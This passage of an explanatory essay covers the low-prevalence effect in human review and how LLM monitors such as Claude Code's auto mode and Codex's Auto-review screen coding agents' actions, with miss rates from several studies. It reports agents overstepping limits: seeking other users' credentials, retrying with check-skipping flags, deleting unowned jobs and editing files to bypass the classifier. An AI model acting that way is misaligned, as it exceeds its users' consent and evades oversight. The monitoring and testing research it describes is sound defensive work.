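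This fits the earlier finding that adding common targets did not help people find rare ones, and it limits how much inserted failures can help reviewers of an agent's work. If a developer inserts only overbroad deletions, reviewers may get better at catching deletions but not leaked credentials. Letters are an extreme case, because a T and an O share no features. Becker and colleagues think that varied examples from one category, such as weapons, might help people find other members of that category, but nobody has shown this for inserted targets.

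The improvement was also modest for the number of targets added. In a later experiment, with 50 extra targets for every 150 ordinary displays, recall rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. In the running example, raising the share of failures to 25% would take about 3,300 inserted failures for every 10,000 actions if a person reviewed everything. If the person reviewed only the monitor's 104 alarms, about 29 would be enough. A developer can therefore keep reviewers in practice with far fewer inserted failures if an automatic monitor first removes most of the harmless actions.

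Inserting something unrelated to the real target is less promising. In *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, Paavola and Moore (2025) had volunteers watch a screen of pulsing disks and report any disk that stayed faint for too long. People missed a larger share of these events when they were less common. Half of the volunteers also had to report a red circle that flashed occasionally. This narrowed the gap between common and rare events, but only because people missed more of the common ones. The "rare" events had a probability of 25%, so the experiment is weak evidence about events that happen once in a thousand.

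### Feedback

Bursts with feedback helped, but feedback throughout a search makes the low-prevalence effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found a significantly larger shift in the criterion when people were told after every trial whether they had been right. A likely reason is that when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was no target, so people learn to expect none. In a burst, they learn from the feedback that targets are common.

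Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people search for a T when 80% or 20% of the displays contained one. With feedback, 106 volunteers missed more targets and gave up sooner at 20% than at 80%. Without feedback, another 98 showed no reliable change in misses but raised more false alarms at 20%. Cox suggests that people who see few targets and get no feedback come to suspect they are missing some, so they start counting doubtful cases as targets.

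Removing feedback does not always prevent the extra misses. Fleck and Mitroff gave their volunteers no feedback, and the volunteers still missed three times as many rare tools as common ones. But the volunteers did not need feedback to learn how common the tools were, because Fleck and Mitroff had warned them that tools would be rare and told them the frequency before each set of images.

In a mammogram task that Caruso and colleagues describe, exaggerating how many cancers people had missed made them report cancer too readily. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) also describes false feedback as a remedy for missing rare targets. An employer could hardly keep lying to its reviewers, but inserting failures into their work allows honest feedback with a similar effect. Becker and colleagues found that extra targets helped even without feedback, but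 they still recommend feedback because people who miss an inserted target otherwise never learn that it was there.

People who label training data often get no feedback, so they may drift towards calling too many things failures. When failures are rare, even a few false alarms can outnumber the real failures. A developer can check for drift by mixing in actions whose correct labels it already knows, including harmless ones that look suspicious. If a labeller marks more of the harmless actions as failures than they did a month earlier, their criterion has probably loosened.

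## Automatic review of coding agents' actions

Coding agents used to ask the user for permission before running most commands. Users, like airport screeners, had to spot rare problems, and few looked closely. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 93% of requests, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Some users turned the requests off altogether. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each added an option to have a language model review the agent's actions, called auto mode at Anthropic and Auto-review at OpenAI. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new terminal sessions now start in auto mode on every plan.

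### Overeager actions

Most of the failures these reviewers look for come from agents trying to help. Anthropic calls such actions overeager and gives examples from its own staff's sessions. An agent told "cancel my job" picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. Another agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. When a safety check stopped a deployment, an agent tried again with an option that skips the check.

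Agents also make plain mistakes. According to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, GPT-5.6 deleted some users' files when it tried to redefine the home directory as a temporary folder and then deleted the real home directory (quoted in Willison, July 2026). This happened most often when users had given the agent full access without Auto-review, so no monitor checked the command.

### How the two reviewers decide

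Auto mode treats actions in three ways:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, run without review. So do specific commands that the user has allowed.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because the user can normally inspect and undo them with version control.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier.

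The classifier was originally Claude Sonnet 4.6 with long written instructions. These include more than 20 rules about what to block, a list of exceptions and a description of the servers and services the user trusts. They also tell the model to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

The classifier first decides immediately whether to block the action, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it reads the same material again and reasons before deciding. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which might persuade the classifier to approve something dangerous, and the output of the agent's tools, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker.

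OpenAI's Auto-review relies more on a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent can edit files in certain folders and run local commands. The reviewer receives only requests to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review* describes the reviewer as a second Codex agent that follows a written policy, which companies and users can edit. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it also receives tool outputs and can run read-only checks. It can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has given it enough evidence of authorisation.

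Both reviewers are largely general-purpose models following instructions, so their developers have no loss function where they could weight failures more heavily. The developers can instead change the rules and the information the model sees, and they need real failures mainly to test whether those changes work.

### Misses and false alarms at each stage

In March 2026, Anthropic published results on three sets of actions: 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions that an employee had denied or someone had flagged afterwards, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to outsiders.

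| | False alarms, ordinary actions | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 95% of the harmless actions that the first had flagged, but also about 11% of the dangerous ones.

A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions means nine misses, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 6.6% does not correspond to a whole number of misses (three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%), so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. The collection is small because it includes only cases where an agent attempted something dangerous in a real session and somebody noticed. The classifier may be worse at catching failures that nobody noticed.

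The 5.7% miss rate on synthetic cases has a much narrower interval, about 4% to 7%, entirely below the interval for real cases. A developer with only the synthetic test would have expected a third as many misses as occurred on the real cases. But the two collections also contain different kinds of failure. Sending passwords to an unknown server is wrong under almost any request, while deleting a branch may be what the user wanted.

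### Precision and retries

Suppose one reviewed action in 1,000 is dangerous. In a million actions, auto mode would catch 830 of the 1,000 dangerous ones and block about 4,000 harmless ones, so its precision would be about 17%. The first stage alone would catch 934 but raise about 85,000 false alarms, for a precision of 1.1%. The uncertainty about the miss rate hardly affects the estimate of auto mode's precision, which would be 15% if the classifier missed 30% of dangerous actions and 19% if it missed 9%.

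Most of auto mode's alarms would be false, but each goes first to the agent, along with the reason for it and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After a false alarm, the agent usually has to retry only once.

Suppose a dangerous action takes 1,000 minutes to repair. If each false alarm takes 10 minutes of a person's time, then under the rule given earlier, the monitor should block an action when its probability of being dangerous exceeds 10/1,010, or about 1%. If a false alarm takes only a minute of the agent's time, the threshold falls to about 0.1%.

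Retries also give an agent more chances to get a dangerous action approved. If an agent tried three different commands that would do the same damage, and the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each, at least one would get through 43% of the time. To limit this, auto mode stops and asks a person after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. When no person is available, it ends the session.

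Auto-review interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. OpenAI also tells the agent not to pursue the same result through a workaround. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and can still deny it.

The share of sessions that include a denial is weak evidence of whether the denials are right. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, included a denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier works without slowing legitimate tasks. But with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of including a wrong denial.

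### Misjudged consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the dangerous action, such as a deletion or a change to shared infrastructure, but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent force-pushed, which overwrites a branch's history on the server. The classifier also sometimes treated approval of one action as approval of similar ones later. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

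Examples of dangerous commands would do little to correct this error, because the classifier already knows that force-pushing is dangerous. Training examples would have to show the same command with different evidence of consent:

| What the user said before the agent force-pushed | Correct decision |
|---|---|
| "Clean up the PR." | Block |
| "Combine the commits in this PR and force-push the result." | Allow |
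| "Force-push the other branch." | Block |
| "Why does this PR have so many commits?" | Block |

The allowed case matters as much as the others, because without it the monitor could learn to block every force-push. The examples would also have to vary the scope of the user's consent, including which branch the user named and whether an earlier approval covered one action or the whole session.

### Why an independent test found 81% missed

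Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report a much higher miss rate for auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Many requests were deliberately vague. Some asked the agent to deal with "my" old jobs and others just "the" old jobs, but in both cases the answer key allowed only the user's own. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 had a target outside the answer key, and auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81%).

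Of those 115 actions, 51 never reached the classifier. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and of stored files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command-line tool, it edited the lists directly, and auto mode allows edits inside the project without sending them to the classifier. No change to the classifier would close this gap, because it doesn't review these edits.

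The classifier allowed 64 (70%) of the 91 forbidden actions that reached it. It also blocked 22 of the 69 permitted actions it reviewed, so making it stricter would have raised an already high false alarm rate.

Most of the remaining gap between 70% and Anthropic's 17% is probably due to the tests' different definitions of failure. Somebody had noticed and objected to each of Anthropic's 52 actions. In the stress test, a forbidden target often differed from a permitted one only in its owner or ticket number. Ji and colleagues warn that the two rates are not comparable and do not contradict each other.

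Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a more specific explanation in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. In November 2026, they ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on a third agent, Qwen Code. The reviewers missed 54% of forbidden actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. But 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that the reviewers could only have guessed, because the rules appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool output.

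The researchers then added a sentence to each request that stated the limits, for example that the agent could delete only development files owned by a particular user and belonging to a particular component. The reviewers judged the same actions again:

| Reviewer | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
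| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Misses and false alarms both fell, which changing the threshold could not have achieved. The agents had also been guessing what the limits were. When they repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

These results are a best case, because Yang and colleagues took the added sentences from the answer key. Real users would leave out some limits and get others wrong. The figures for Claude Code are also noisy. It judged the same 24 forbidden actions three times under the original requests and missed 13, 10 and 16.

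A stronger model did not solve the problem. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84 forbidden actions, and Qwen Code's rose from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

Tool outputs helped the reviewer only when it also knew the rules. Across ten model settings, adding tool outputs to the original requests left the miss rate about the same, at 62% with them and 58% without. When the requests stated the limits, adding tool outputs reduced the miss rate from 9% to 2%. For example, a list of who owns each job is useful only if the reviewer knows whose jobs the agent may cancel. This may help explain why Anthropic's classifier did worse on overeager actions when it could also read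 the agent's messages and tool outputs.

Some of Codex's remaining misses followed from its policy. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but only medium-risk, and approved 16 of them. In its reasons, it usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible. Whether these are failures depends on whether the developer wants to block every unauthorised action or only the seriously harmful ones.

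The same problem would affect a monitor trained on labelled failures. If nothing in its input distinguishes a forbidden deletion from a permitted one, the monitor can't learn about consent from the label and may learn to block deletions in general. A developer would need to add the missing rule to the input or leave the example out of training.

### Dangers that the command does not reveal

A reviewer can also know exactly what the user wants and still not know what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which developers use to remove old build files and rebuild a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so it could remove the source code and its entire history instead of only the build files.

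The Caper system runs each of the agent's commands in an isolated copy of the workspace before deciding whether to accept it. It records which files the command changed, whether the command read any passwords and whether it tried to use the network. A language model compares these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the results; otherwise, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

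To test this, the researchers built 102 tasks in which a normal-looking tool deleted or overwrote an important file. They paired each with a safe task that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. Caper allowed harm in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems, and blocked a command in only one of the 102 safe tasks. Reviewers that relied on text tended to block the command in both tasks of a pair or in neither. Observing the command's effects reduced both harm and false alarms, while asking a model to predict them reduced only harm.

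One of the six systems was auto mode, but Wu and colleagues replaced its classifier with an OpenAI model, so the result does not measure the performance of Anthropic's product. A trial run also cannot undo anything that has left the machine, such as an email or a change to a remote database. Caper therefore disconnects the network, which would prevent an agent from doing some ordinary work.

Anthropic has added a more limited version of this idea. The classifier now receives the repository's current state before the agent runs a Git command that could discard unsaved work. It also checks whether the destination is public or private before the agent uploads code.

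### People and auto mode on the same commands

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans and supported the decision with an experiment, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

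| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' judgement to auto mode would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they helped least with the commands it missed.

The testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Dangerous requests were rare, so the low-prevalence effect may have contributed to the decline.

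A stricter criterion probably does not explain most of the misses, though. Users of Claude Code reject about 3% of all requests. If the testers rejected 3% of harmless requests, their d′ was about 0.8. With the same false alarm rate, an observer with the d′ of 2.56 from the earlier example would have caught about 75% of the dangerous commands. The 3% comes from different people doing real work, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that many testers approved the commands without reading them.

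The study has several limits. Anthropic paid for it, published it and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers' own files were not at risk, and they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. The announcement gives no false alarm rate for the testers or auto mode in this experiment, which matters because a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas most of auto mode's earlier misses depended on what the user had agreed to.

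The result therefore compares auto mode with people who approve requests out of habit. In March, Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that auto mode was better than constant requests for approval but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run.

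Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model judged that serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose which mode to work in. One engineer told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure so that he can check each action himself. If others do the same, the manual sessions include more work in which a mistake could be serious.

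### Testing on synthetic attacks

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the attacks that auto mode had missed. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

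Auto mode caught about half of the held-out attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it originally missed 12% of the held-out attacks, it would now miss about 6% plus 2% of 88%, or just under 8%. Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% for the shared and held-out attacks together.

The held-out test is good evidence that the changes did more than block the attacks Apollo had shared. It is weaker evidence that the classifier got better at separating dangerous actions from harmless ones, because Anthropic did not publish false alarm rates from before and after the changes. The attacks were also more malicious than Claude's own mistakes, so the 7% does not replace the 17% measured on real overeager actions.

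OpenAI had to use synthetic cases too, because its own traffic contained too few dangerous actions for testing. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review blocked 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. They don't give the number of cases, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. In a related test on planted instructions, the researchers often agreed that the actions Auto-review had allowed were not serious enough to block.

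In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, only 720 went beyond the sandbox and reached the reviewer. The reviewer denied 7, about 1% of the actions it reviewed but only 0.07% of all actions, so the sandbox greatly reduces how often the reviewer can interrupt the agent. If the reviewer caught 90% of dangerous actions here too, at most about 8 dangerous actions reached it, or fewer than one per 1,000 actions the agent took.

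The snapshot doesn't cover harm inside the sandbox, where an agent can still overwrite the user's work. The measured false alarm rate is also uncertain. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a separate sample of requests that users had approved. If the requests it denied were all harmless, its false alarm rate on reviewed actions would be 0.9%. But users approve nearly everything, so some of those denials may have been correct.

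### Building synthetic failures from real sessions

A capable agent may notice that a test scenario is artificial and behave differently, so its failures there may not resemble those in real use. Lim and Neo (2026) tried to reduce this problem in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* by starting with real coding sessions from SWE-chat. They cut each session off partway through and had the agent under test continue it, while a language model simulated the user and the computer.

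The researchers created three situations. In one, the agent's own login failed while a colleague's valid credentials lay in a nearby file. In another, the agent had to change a file that was locked against editing. In the third, the user only asked questions, so any change the agent made was unrequested. Running all three on 100 sessions with three agents produced 900 continuations.

A judge compared 90 of the continuations with other real sessions and picked the continuation as more realistic 42% of the time. In the same kind of comparison, the judge picked the original sessions 43% of the time and scenarios built from scratch 29% of the time. No agent said outright that it was in a test, but five of the 900 continuations contained remarks that might have expressed suspicion.

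The method still needs many attempts to collect some kinds of failure. Agents misused the colleague's credentials in only 1% to 6% of continuations, depending on the model. At a rate of 3%, collecting the 300 failures needed to show a miss rate below 1% would take about 10,000 continuations. That is fewer than the 600,000 natural actions in the earlier example, but all 300 failures would be of one kind, which the developer had thought of in advance.
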